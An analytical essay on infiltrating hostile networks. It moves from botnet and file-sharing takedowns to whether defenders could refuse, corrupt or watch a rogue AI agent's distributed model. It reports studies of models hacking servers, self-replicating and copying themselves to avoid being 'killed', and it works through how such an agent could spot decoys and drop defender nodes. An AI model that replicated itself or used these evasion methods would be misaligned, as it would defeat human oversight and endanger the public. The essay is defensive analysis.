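An open network, including one run by criminals, can't reliably keep out one party with many identities. Researchers, companies and police have taken advantage of this for more than twenty years. *Infiltration* means running machines that join a hostile network as ordinary members to disrupt it from inside.

Most cases involve *botnets*, networks of computers that criminals have hijacked with malicious software and control remotely. The more familiar way to fight a botnet is to seize the equipment its operators rely on. In March 2026, US authorities acted against the internet domains and virtual servers behind four botnets, which according to the Justice Department had infected millions of devices, mostly ones such as web cameras and routers. Authorities can also remove the malicious software from the hijacked computers. An infiltrator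 instead interferes with the messages that the hijacked computers exchange. Large operations often combine these methods.

### Storm: burying the operators' messages

Some criminals protect their botnets against seizure by running them without a central command server. In these peer-to-peer botnets, the hijacked computers (bots) find one another and pass on the information they need to receive orders. Storm, which spread by email from the end of 2006, was the most widespread peer-to-peer botnet when Holz, Steiner and colleagues studied it in *Measurements and Mitigation of Peer-to-Peer-based Botnets* (2008).

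Each Storm bot computed one of 32 search terms from the day's date and looked it up in the network. Storm's operators, who could compute the same terms, used them to publish directions to a server that gave the bots their orders. The network stored anything published under a term without checking who had published it. Holz and colleagues could collect the terms for future days by running the malicious software on their own computer with the clock set forward.

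Joining was easy because one lightweight program could create thousands of false members on a single machine. The researchers introduced about 17 million. Storm had between 5,000 and 40,000 bots online at a time in the private network it began using in October 2007.

The researchers first tried to surround a search term with false members, so that every lookup would end at one of them. This failed because the network stored each entry on twenty computers, which could be anywhere. They then flooded the term with false entries, sending these to some 2,200 computers in rounds of about five seconds. About 400 of the computers accepted them. An ordinary search stops once it has enough results, so the real entries almost disappeared from view within minutes, but they came back when the flooding stopped.

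Holz and colleagues tested flooding on one of Storm's search terms, measured the effect with ordinary search software instead of bots, and concluded that flooding all the terms would disrupt the botnet. The different versions of Storm together used roughly 1,000 terms a day. Flooding them all at the pace used in the test would take about 440,000 messages per second for as long as the botnet existed. A program that queried every computer in the network still found the real entries, so Storm's operators could also have countered the flooding by changing how the bots searched.

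The operators' main change during the study was moving their bots to the private network. It scrambled every message with a fixed key, which separated the bots from ordinary users of the file-sharing network where the bots had been hiding. But researchers could extract the key from the malicious software, and the messages still carried no proof of who had written them.

### What signatures protect and what they don't

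Later botnets fixed this. *P2PWNED* (Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, 2013) compared Storm with its successors and tested attacks on the four families of peer-to-peer botnet active in November 2012. All four signed their commands. A *digital signature* is a code computed from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the message came from the holder of the secret key and is unaltered.

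In 2008, researchers showed that anybody could send Storm's bots programs that the bots would run. Signatures prevented this in the newer botnets, so defenders who joined one could not order the bots to stop sending spam or to delete the malicious software. At most, they could repeat an old command, which worked in Zeus and one version of ZeroAccess because nothing in the commands showed that they had already been used.

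Signatures did not protect the connections between bots. Each bot keeps a list of other bots to contact, and it has to accept new entries because computers constantly join and leave. It can't verify that a new entry is a real bot, because that would require a central authority, which these botnets are designed to avoid. In *sinkholing*, defenders exploit this by getting their own machines onto as many lists as possible and pushing the other entries off, until each bot can reach only the defenders' machines. Defenders also have to block any backup channel through which the operators could regain control.

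How hard a botnet is to disrupt this way depends mainly on how its bots handle their lists of neighbors. Kelihos bots preferred the most recently active neighbors and let an unknown machine replace the whole list at once. Defenders took over one version in September 2011 and the next in March 2012. The operators released a new version each time, and the third used practically the same design, so Rossow and colleagues expected the same attack to work again.

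Rossow and colleagues called Sality's design "extremely resilient" to sinkholing. Each bot rated its neighbors by whether they answered requests correctly, and a newcomer could replace only neighbors with a low reputation. The researchers' machines followed the rules, earned a high reputation and spread to many neighbor lists, but they couldn't push out real bots that had done the same. The researchers found one flaw that got around this, but it worked only on bots that accepted incoming connections. Fewer than 1% of the addresses that contacted their monitoring machine had also answered their direct requests.

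Zeus bots blocked any address that sent too many requests, which forced an attacker to work slowly. A bot that had received no update for seven days tried built-in addresses, then domain names chosen at random from a list of 1,000 new ones generated each week.

| Botnet | Signed commands | Which neighbors a newcomer can replace | Backup channel | What infiltration achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
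| Storm | No | Any | None | Hid the entries under one search term while the flooding lasted |
| Kelihos | Yes | Less recently active ones | Changing network addresses behind a fixed domain name | Two versions taken over, a third followed |
| ZeroAccess | Yes | Less recently active ones | None | A prototype overwrote bots' lists completely |
| Zeus | Yes | Any, but with limits on request rates | 1,000 domain names a week | Operators lost control in 2014 |
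| Sality | Yes | Those with a low reputation | None | Operators lost control in 2026 |

Partial attacks achieved little. When Rossow and colleagues cut off a single bot that accepted incoming connections, it soon recovered, because other bots still had it on their lists and contacted it. An attack therefore has to reach nearly the whole botnet before the botnet can repair itself, which favors one coordinated effort over several small ones. Separate groups also interfere with each other. Holz and colleagues found false members from several other institutions in Storm's network and had to remove them from their own counts.

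### GameOver Zeus and Sality

The peer-to-peer version of Zeus, known as GameOver Zeus, stole banking passwords and, by the FBI's estimate, caused more than $100 million in losses. Rossow and colleagues counted about 140,000 bots in one day of monitoring in 2012. They concluded that stopping the botnet would require both attacking the bots' peer lists and getting several domain registries to cooperate.

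The operation began on May 30, 2014. It followed months of technical and legal work, according to *GameOver* (2014) by CrowdStrike, a security company that provided expertise. The Justice Department had obtained civil and criminal orders from a federal court in Pittsburgh that allowed it to redirect the bots' requests for instructions away from the criminals and to substitute servers. The judge first issued a temporary restraining order, then extended it with a preliminary injunction after a hearing.

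In a later report to the court, the Justice Department stated that all or nearly all of the active bots now communicated only with the substitute server. Traffic to that server showed that the number of infected computers had fallen by 31%, so more than two thirds of the computers originally infected still had the malicious software, though the operators could no longer use it. Unlike simply breaking the connections, sinkholing lets defenders see which computers still need cleaning.

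Brett Stone-Gross, one of the researchers behind the 2013 comparison, warned in eWEEK's *Law Enforcement Crackdown Targets Gameover Botnet, Cryptolocker* that nothing prevented the operators who had lost the botnet from building another from scratch, as other groups had often done.

Sality survived for another twelve years, until authorities from the US and Europe, CrowdStrike and the nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation disrupted it on August 31, 2026. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike manipulated the bots' lists so that the network permanently lost access to the infected machines. Authorities seized Sality's domains at the same time. The operation also took down the web addresses from which bots downloaded further software, according to *23-Year-Old Sality P2P Botnet Disrupted* (Arghire, 2026). This was a sensible precaution, because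 Rossow and colleagues had warned that the operators might regain control through software Sality had already installed.

The operation cut off more than 15,000 computers, as Martin (2026) reports in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*. In 2012, Rossow and colleagues had seen about a million internet addresses a day. One computer can use several addresses, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but most of the botnet had probably disappeared before the takedown. Reputation scores made Sality hard to infiltrate but didn't prevent the takeover. Tillmann Werner of CrowdStrike, who also co-wrote the 2013 comparison, called it the company's most complex takeover yet. Europol traces the work behind it back to 2017.

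### False songs on file-sharing networks

The record industry infiltrated networks whose members had joined voluntarily. Its first major target, Napster, kept a central index of who was sharing which songs, and US courts effectively shut the service down in 2001. KaZaA, which became the most popular file-sharing system, spread its index over more than 20,000 of its users' computers. Record companies sued individual users, and some also hired firms such as Overpeer to fill the network with unusable copies of their songs.

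A typical false copy had tens of seconds of noise in the middle. The firms offered these copies in large numbers under the song's real title. People who downloaded one often left it in their shared folder, where others downloaded it, so honest users helped spread the false copies.

*Pollution in P2P File Sharing Systems* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2005) measured the result. In May 2004 the researchers searched nearly all of KaZaA's index for seven recent hit songs, each available in 174,000 to 1.8 million copies. A program then tested the most common versions and counted a file as polluted if it wouldn't decode or if its length differed from the CD version's by more than 10%.

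The share of polluted copies ranged from 19% for "Ocean Avenue" to 76.8% for "My Band", and was above half for four of the seven songs. For two songs, the researchers also listened to all 651 versions that had passed the test. Between 7 and 8% were polluted copies that the program had missed, so the real rates were somewhat higher. Of five older hits, three had pollution rates below 2%, which makes it unlikely that careless copying explains the rates for new songs.

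KaZaA let users rate files, but fewer than 2% of copies had a rating. Even a good rating was unreliable, since about half of the well-rated copies of "My Band" were polluted. Liang and colleagues concluded that the polluters were rating their own files and introducing new false versions faster than users could mark old ones as bad. Some users posted hashes of good files on message boards, but each hash identified only one exact version, and a single song could have almost 50,000.

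The polluters later found a method that took fewer resources and didn't require them to send anyone a file. In *The Index Poisoning Attack in P2P File Sharing Systems*, Liang, Naoumov and Ross describe how a single machine could advertise thousands of nonexistent versions of a song. The index didn't check whether an advertised file existed, and users who tried to download one saw a message that the program needed more sources. As a defense, the paper proposes that users' computers share blacklists of the sources of false entries.

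Pollution made popular new songs tedious to download, but it did not shut down the network. In June 2005, the network that KaZaA and several other programs shared still had more than two million computers online at once. Neither paper measured how many people stopped trying to download songs and bought the CD instead.

### What courts have allowed

KaZaA's users downloaded the false files themselves, so the polluters didn't have to change anything on other people's computers. Police operations against botnets often involve such changes, and in the United States these operations have relied on court orders.

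The most recent operation to act on infected machines targeted Gootloader, malicious software that had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. Criminals used it to break into computers and sold the access to extortionists. In *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026), the Justice Department announced on November 12 that it had worked under warrants and with foreign authorities to remove the software from more than 100 servers, including hijacked websites, and seize domain names. Infiltration was unnecessary because the operators delivered and controlled the software through those servers and domains.

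An operation from April 2026 gives a better idea of the limits. A Russian military intelligence unit had hijacked home and office routers and changed their settings, so that requests for certain websites went to servers under its control. With a court's permission, the FBI sent the routers commands that collected evidence of the hijacking, restored the normal settings and closed the way in. According to the Justice Department, these limits applied:

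- The operation covered only routers in the United States, although the unit had stolen access credentials for thousands of them worldwide.
- The government first tested the commands extensively on the affected models.
- The commands did not collect the content of the owners' communications.
- Owners could undo the changes at any time by resetting the router.
- The FBI worked with internet providers to notify the owners.

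An earlier operation used a botnet's own software against it. Russian military hackers had taken over routers that criminals had infected with the Moobot program. The Justice Department used Moobot to copy and delete stolen and malicious files on the routers, and reversibly changed the routers' settings to keep the hackers out. It was also allowed to briefly record where traffic was going, but not its content, to see whether the hackers were trying to interfere with the operation.

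In all these cases the courts allowed officials to redirect, delete or reset something to help the victims, who owned the infected computers. None of these measures gave false results to people using a service. Only the music polluters, which were private companies, did that.

### What a signature can't vouch for

The botnet cases are an imperfect guide to a language model split across many machines, mainly because the two kinds of network carry different data. A botnet's operator writes a command before sending it and can send the same one to every bot. A single signature therefore protects the command as it passes through any number of untrusted computers. A hostile member can withhold the command but can't alter it without being noticed.

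A model's parameters can have the same protection, since somebody can sign or hash them in advance. This doesn't work for activations, because they depend on the prompt and on every token generated so far, and nobody knows their correct values until some machine has computed them. A node can sign the activations it sends, but its signature is equally valid on a wrong one. To sign only correct activations, somebody would first have to check the node's work, either by repeating it or by requiring a cryptographic proof, which takes much more computation.

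In this respect a split model is more like KaZaA than a modern botnet, and it is harder to protect than KaZaA was. A song stays the same, so one person who has listened to a file can share its hash with everyone else. Most activations are needed for only one conversation, so a list of known good ones would be little use. Noise in the middle of a song is also obvious to anyone who plays it, whereas an answer with one wrong number can look normal.

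The data that bots steal and send back is one kind of botnet traffic that no operator can sign in advance. Rossow and colleagues proposed, but did not carry out, feeding Zeus large amounts of invented banking details until the stolen data was no longer worth buying or using. This is the closest counterpart to a node that returns wrong activations.

Infiltrators also do more damage in a chain than in a botnet. If 5% of a botnet's members are infiltrators who do nothing, the other 95% can still send spam. In a serving network, the same share of infiltrators could corrupt about two thirds of 22-stage chains.

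On the other hand, a botnet's operators want as many computers as they can get, so they have to let strangers in. Someone who wants to run a model needs only enough machines to hold it. Shard used seven and doesn't let anyone else join. The operator of a network that small can choose every node personally, keep a fixed list of them and never accept a new one on another node's recommendation, so the network can do without the features that let defenders into Storm, Kelihos and eventually Sality.

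## Could defenders sabotage a rogue agent's distributed model?

A rogue agent is an AI system outside any lawful operator's control. If defenders controlled some of the machines it runs on, they could do to the agent what a malicious node can do to an ordinary user. How much that would achieve depends on how the agent runs its model.

The rogue agent is still hypothetical. According to Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026), AI systems have broken into other people's computers and out of the environments their developers kept them in, but none has fully escaped. In 2024 the research organization METR gave the name *rogue replication* to the threat of autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown.

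The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the skills this would take. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that success rates on these tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. On AISI's RepliBench benchmark, the five best models of late 2025 were good at getting computing power and money but weak at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes AISI as saying that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions".

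Tests from 2026 suggest that copying is getting easier. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave models a single prompt telling them to break into a server and install a working copy of an open model there. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs it didn't refuse. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model that runs on one data-center GPU, succeeded 33% of the time. In another test, copies of the Qwen model spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. The targets were easy because each had one deliberate flaw and no other defenses. In June, Mogensen (2026) reported on a prototype worm that learns as it spreads, in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*.

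A model that can copy itself won't necessarily try. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) describes a study in which 11 of 32 models copied themselves when given prompts like "prevent yourself from being killed". AISI had seen no evidence of spontaneous attempts by the end of its testing in 2025.

In work for RAND, a US research institute, Vermeer explores three responses that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with global reach: an electromagnetic pulse from high altitude, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI tools. The last comes closest to sabotage. 112.ua's *Rand Corporation on the AI disaster response plan* describes it as "hunter-killer" AI that would destroy the rogue system. Vermeer deliberately leaves out more localized measures, which would include infiltration. RepliBench and the experiments by Air and colleagues measure what models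 can do, not how to sabotage them. The argument for infiltration therefore has to combine evidence from the replication tests, the ways split models fail, and the history of botnets.

### Three ways for an agent to run

*The agent gets its answers from an open network.* *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents, such as those built with the OpenClaw software, that consist of a few text files and rely on an outside model. Copying such an agent requires only copying its files, not stealing or moving a large model, but the agent depends on whoever runs the model it uses. That could be an open network like Petals.

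*The agent splits a model across hijacked machines.* In the Anthropic study *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether cheap household devices could run a model this way. They split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each. 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) explains that each box ran two layers, in an arrangement similar to Petals. The model produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a 500-token answer would take 21 minutes.

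That is slow, but criminals have already hijacked many such devices. At its peak, the Kimwolf botnet had more than two million, mostly TV boxes and cheap routers. 量子位 reports an estimate that this many devices could run 133,000 copies of the model at once, with the combined computing power of about 40 H100 GPUs.

*The agent keeps a whole copy on each machine.* Air and colleagues tested this arrangement. Each copy had all the model's parameters, ran on its own server and needed nothing from outside after the transfer.

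The evidence for the split case is the thinnest. The researchers, not an agent, divided the model over the TV boxes. In a separate test on eight simulated devices, the large open model GLM-5.2 had to install a much smaller model on each, and it reached all eight in four of five trials. Neither test had an agent set up a split model on machines it had hijacked itself. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) notes that Zhou and Freeman call the results an upper bound because the simulated devices required no login, and quotes them as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports harsher criticism from Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux project. He said the researchers had set the test up to succeed and that it still "failed to demonstrate the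 headline".

### The argument

The case for feeding a rogue agent wrong results rests on five premises:

1. The agent relies on nodes it cannot vouch for.
2. Defenders can run some of these nodes, or already own some of the machines the agent has hijacked.
3. Wrong results do damage before the agent notices them.
4. The agent can't cheaply find the nodes responsible and drop them.
5. The harm to other people is acceptable, and the law allows it.

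Refusing to serve the agent doesn't require the third premise. Only watching the agent requires neither the third premise nor most of the fourth, because a checker will find no errors in the output of a node that computes correctly.

### Does the agent have to rely on strangers?

An agent that buys computation from an open network is exposed to sabotage only while it stays there. It could move to a commercial provider or rent a GPU, though this costs more and may require a false identity. Sabotage could therefore make the open network useless to the agent without stopping it from running elsewhere.

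The agent may control all the software on a hijacked TV box, but the box's owner can still unplug it, open it up or record everything it sends. The agent also can't reliably tell whether it has broken into a TV box in a living room or a *honeypot*, a decoy machine that somebody left for it to find. The first premise is strongest for hijacked machines, because each answer depends on 15 of them.

A whole copy of the model depends on one machine, whose owner can ruin that copy without affecting the others. The main exception to this independence in Air and colleagues' experiments was that some agents downloaded the model from Hugging Face, the public site for open models, instead of copying it from the previous machine. Nobody had suggested this to them. A public site could in principle refuse such downloads, but it would have to distinguish them from everyone else's.

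Splitting each copy of the model across several machines lets defenders reach more copies. If 1% of the hijacked machines are decoys and each machine holds a whole copy, defenders control 1% of the copies. If each copy is split across 15 machines, about 14% of the copies (1 − 0.99^15) include at least one decoy.

An agent therefore has good reason to avoid splitting its model if it can, which may be the most serious objection to relying on sabotage. Smaller models keep getting better. Zhou and Freeman estimate that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 at replication by the end of 2026 if they improve at their historical rate. In Air and colleagues' tests, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model already did better than an earlier one with 122 billion.

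For now, a model that fits on one very cheap device is much weaker than a larger one. Saxton ran a one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on a small home-lighting controller with 4 gigabytes of memory, and gave the model a list of three devices it could use. It tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and doesn't exist. An agent that needs a capable model has to split it across devices, buy access to it or find bigger machines, and there are far fewer hijackable servers with an 80-gigabyte GPU than TV boxes.

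### Can defenders get inside?

Anyone can join an open network, and one party can join under many names, so defenders could quickly make up a large share of a small network. But if a company runs the marketplace or forwards the requests, it would be simpler to ask that company to close the agent's account. Infiltration makes sense mainly where no central party can close the account, or where the one that can refuses to do so.

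If the agent uses hijacked machines, defenders would need decoys for it to hijack. If it picks its victims at random, the share of decoys among its machines will match their share of all the vulnerable devices it can reach. One percent of two million devices would be 20,000 decoys, which would cost $1.1 million if they were real TV boxes. Simulating them would take little computing. If two million boxes have the power of 40 H100s, one H100 can do the work of 50,000 boxes, and it doesn't need to store thousands of different models because all the boxes serve the same one. It would be harder to make 20,000 simulated devices appear to be in 20,000 different homes.

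Defenders can attract whole copies in the same way, but a believable decoy has to be powerful enough to run the entire model.

### Refusal with eight stages

The simplest thing a defender's node can do is refuse to serve the agent. Suppose a model has eight stages, and defenders hold a fraction *f* of the nodes at each one. A random chain of one node per stage avoids all of them with probability (1 − *f*)^8, so an agent that starts over with a new chain after every refusal needs 1/(1 − *f*)^8 attempts on average. That is 2.3 attempts if defenders hold 10% of the nodes and 17 if they hold 30%.

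This sounds impressive at 30%, but starting over is a poor strategy. The client in Petals replaces only the node that failed and keeps the rest of the chain. An agent that does the same contacts 8/(1 − *f*) nodes per request on average:

| Nodes held by defenders | Chains with no defender | Attempts per request, starting over | Nodes contacted, starting over | Nodes contacted, replacing only the refusing node |
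|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 1.5 | 10 | 8.4 |
| 10% | 43% | 2.3 | 13 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 6% | 17 | 54 | 11.4 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 256 | 510 | 16 |

If 30% of nodes refuse, the agent has to contact about three and a half extra nodes per request, on top of the eight it needs anyway. In most networks, this adds a delay of seconds. Once the agent has found eight nodes that cooperate, it can keep using them for later requests.

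Even an agent that does start over loses little if it remembers which nodes refused. Each failed attempt exposes one of the defenders' nodes, so in a network of 800 nodes where defenders run 80, the agent fails at most 80 times. With chains chosen at random, it finds half of the 80 within about 50 requests and three quarters within about 100. If defenders run 240 nodes, it finds the first half within about 16 requests, because more frequent refusals expose the nodes faster.

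Defenders can return under new identities, which are easy to create on most open networks. The outcome then depends on whether creating a new identity burdens the defenders more than a failed attempt burdens the agent. Both burdens are small, so neither side gains much. Refusal works properly only when defenders control nearly all the nodes for some stage, just as the botnet infiltrators needed to control nearly the whole botnet.

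### How much damage wrong results would do

A node that returns wrong activations is less obvious than one that refuses requests, and the agent may act on the resulting output. The replication tests did not include corrupted activations, so the following is inferred from how split models behave and how agents work.

At first glance, agents seem vulnerable to sabotage because they work in long sequences of steps. If 1% of a model's answers are wrong in a way that matters, a chat user may never notice. But a 50-step task contains at least one such answer about 40% of the time, and a 200-step task about 87% of the time.

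However, an agent often discovers errors quickly. A program with a mistake in it doesn't run, and a mistyped address doesn't respond. In Air and colleagues' experiments, a run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests. An agent can easily check this and try again if the copy doesn't answer. A wrong answer does lasting damage mainly where nothing in the outside world contradicts it, as with a bad plan or a wrong entry in the agent's records.

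In Zhou and Freeman's experiment, small models left notes of this kind for later copies of themselves. Nolan reports that the success rate at setting up a model on a new device rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Inherited notes could presumably also pass on errors, but a copy that tries a bad instruction and fails can correct it, and the notes in the experiment made the copies more successful on the whole.

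How much one error disrupts differs across the three cases. An agent that buys answers can lose part of a task, but it can ask again elsewhere. When a copy of the model runs on a single captured machine, an error there affects only that copy. When the model is split across 15 hijacked machines, an error wastes the time of all 15, and repeating even one answer is slow at 0.39 tokens per second.

Decoys could slow an agent's spread, by an amount that depends on how many there are. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of hijacked devices to double every few days. If it doubles every three days, it grows about a thousandfold in 30 days without decoys. If every chain containing a decoy is useless and the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of useless chains, 1% decoys would make 14% of chains useless and cut that growth to about 390-fold. With 10% decoys, 79% of chains would be useless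 and growth would be about fourfold. A tenth of all vulnerable devices is a great many decoys, and the calculation assumes that the agent never finds any of them.

### Whether the agent can find the culprits

Every check that protects an honest user also works for a rogue agent. The agent can repeat work on several machines, compare fingerprints, replay single stages or record which nodes were involved in bad answers. Researchers can't restrict a published checker to well-intentioned users, so better verification for volunteer networks also makes an agent's network harder to infiltrate.

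In some ways the agent is better placed than an ordinary user. It can look at all of its own requests without violating anyone's privacy. It also has no reason to be fair. Honest networks work hard to avoid punishing the wrong operator, but an agent that gets a bad answer can drop the entire chain of nodes that produced it. Suppose defenders run 40 of 800 nodes, and each request passes through a chain of eight. Each corrupted answer involves at least one defender, so if the agent notices every bad answer and drops all eight nodes each time, it removes every defender after at most 40 bad answers. It also loses at most 280 of the 760 honest nodes, which it can do without.

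The weak point in this plan is that the agent may not notice every bad answer, since changes as small as those Shi and colleagues tested could well get past its checks too. Defenders who corrupt answers rarely, or in ways that look like ordinary mistakes, would go undetected for longer but do less damage. Language models also make many mistakes on their own, which makes sabotage somewhat harder to identify.

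Checking also requires a machine that the agent can trust. An agent that buys answers because it has no powerful machine can't replay a large model itself, though it could replay one stage at a time or pay a second supplier. If the agent runs on hijacked machines, any machine doing the checking may also be a decoy. Unlike a volunteer network, though, the agent decides what software every machine runs. On identical devices, it could therefore often require results to match exactly, so a decoy couldn't hide errors within an allowed margin. With millions of devices of many makes, this would work only within groups of identical devices.

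The premise hardly applies when each machine runs a whole copy of the model, because the agent doesn't have to find one bad node in a chain. A copy on a captured machine may never discover why its answers are bad, but the other copies only have to ignore its answers.

### Harm to other people

On an open network, the agent is one customer among many. If one request in a thousand comes from the agent, defenders who corrupt every result give 999 corrupted results to other customers for each one they give the agent. Someone who asks about the dose of a medicine could get a wrong answer.

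Defenders would therefore have to single out the agent's requests, which is difficult to do well. Suppose a method recognizes 99% of the agent's requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else's. If 1,000 out of a million requests are the agent's, the method flags 990 of those and 999 innocent ones. Just over half of the corrupted answers would then go to people who have nothing to do with the agent.

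Recognizing the agent's requests by their content would also require defenders to read everyone's prompts. Methods for recovering text from activations work well enough to make this possible, but using them would make the defenders the kind of operator that users of these networks have reason to fear. Identifying the agent by its connection or payments would be less intrusive, but the agent can change both.

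Hijacked machines don't have this problem, because only the agent uses the model that runs on them. Wrong numbers from a defender's decoy therefore reach nobody else. The people at risk are the owners of the other hijacked devices and whoever the agent attacks next, including from the decoy. A decoy may have to scan for new victims or take part in attacks like the other machines in the agent's network. Its owner should block all such traffic, but the agent may then recognize the decoy by its lack of results. The same difficulty arises when a decoy runs a whole copy of the model.

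Wrong results can also make the agent more dangerous. It might attack a target it didn't intend to, or delete something it would otherwise only have copied. The model might also lose some of its restraint. Air and colleagues' 122-billion-parameter Qwen model refused to take part in 77 of 124 runs. Researchers have shown that altered activations can undermine a model's safety training, so defenders who corrupt activations more or less at random can't assume that the model will keep refusing. A broken model is usually less capable, but defenders would have to weigh that against the risk of unpredictable behavior. If the agent has access to a hospital's computers, that risk could easily be reason enough not to sabotage it.

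The legal position is unsettled and probably differs between the three cases. The court orders behind the botnet takedowns offer limited guidance, because none of those operations gave wrong results to people using a service. An operator who joins an open network, accepts payment for correct computation and deliberately sends wrong numbers may be breaking a contract, and possibly the law, whatever the motive. Using only decoys seems easier to justify, because it changes nothing on anyone else's machine. Defenders would presumably need the owners' consent or a court's permission in each country to act on hijacked devices.

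### Refusing, corrupting and observing

Defenders inside an agent's network can refuse to compute, return wrong results, or compute correctly and record what they observe. They can switch between these options, but a node that has refused or corrupted a request may not get another chance to observe.

| | Refusing | Corrupting | Observing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the agent | Delay, small unless defenders hold most of a stage | Failed tasks, possibly erratic behavior | None directly; the defenders' nodes do useful work for it |
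| Exposure | Immediate | Depends on how often and how strongly the node changes results | Low, since the results are correct |
| What defenders learn | That the agent asked for something | Somewhat more, until the agent drops the node | Prompts, neighboring machines, habits over time |
| Risk to others on an open network | Delays for anyone refused by mistake | False answers for anyone misidentified | Loss of privacy for everyone |

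Observing looks like the most useful first step, because people deciding how to respond need to know what they are dealing with. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials advising the president during a global cyberattack. About one game week into the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind the attack and were spreading through digital infrastructure with no known motive. A key need was to work out who or what was responsible before other countries could agree on a response. Defenders with a few machines inside the agent's network might have found this out sooner.

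How much an observer sees depends on how the model is run. On an open network, an observer sees only the agent's requests that pass through its own nodes, mixed with other users' requests. If the model is split across hijacked machines, decoys making up 1% of the devices would be in about 19,000 of 133,000 chains. Each decoy also exchanges data with its neighbors in the chain, which gives defenders the addresses of other hijacked devices whose owners need help. A whole copy reveals the most. In Air and colleagues' experiments, every new copy came with the original prompt, so anyone who captured one could read its instructions in plain text, along with the software it used.

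An observing node has to compute correctly to keep its cover, so defenders give the agent computing power while they watch. If they run 1% of the nodes, they do about 1% of the work, and the agent would probably have found other machines to do it. Helping the agent is easier to accept while it is only spreading than when it is emptying bank accounts, and someone has to decide in advance how much harm would be enough reason to stop watching.

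Corrupting results makes the most sense late in an operation against a model split across hijacked machines, when defenders already have many decoys in place and other people are ready to clean the infected devices. If most of the agent's chains fail for a period, its growth could slow enough for the cleaning to catch up. Corruption without cleaning gives the agent time to find the decoys and a reason to look for them. On an open network, refusing to serve an account confirmed as the agent's does far less harm to other users than corrupting its answers, and it can be much more effective with the network operator's help. If the agent runs whole copies of the model, defenders have to find and disable every copy, as Air and colleagues describe.
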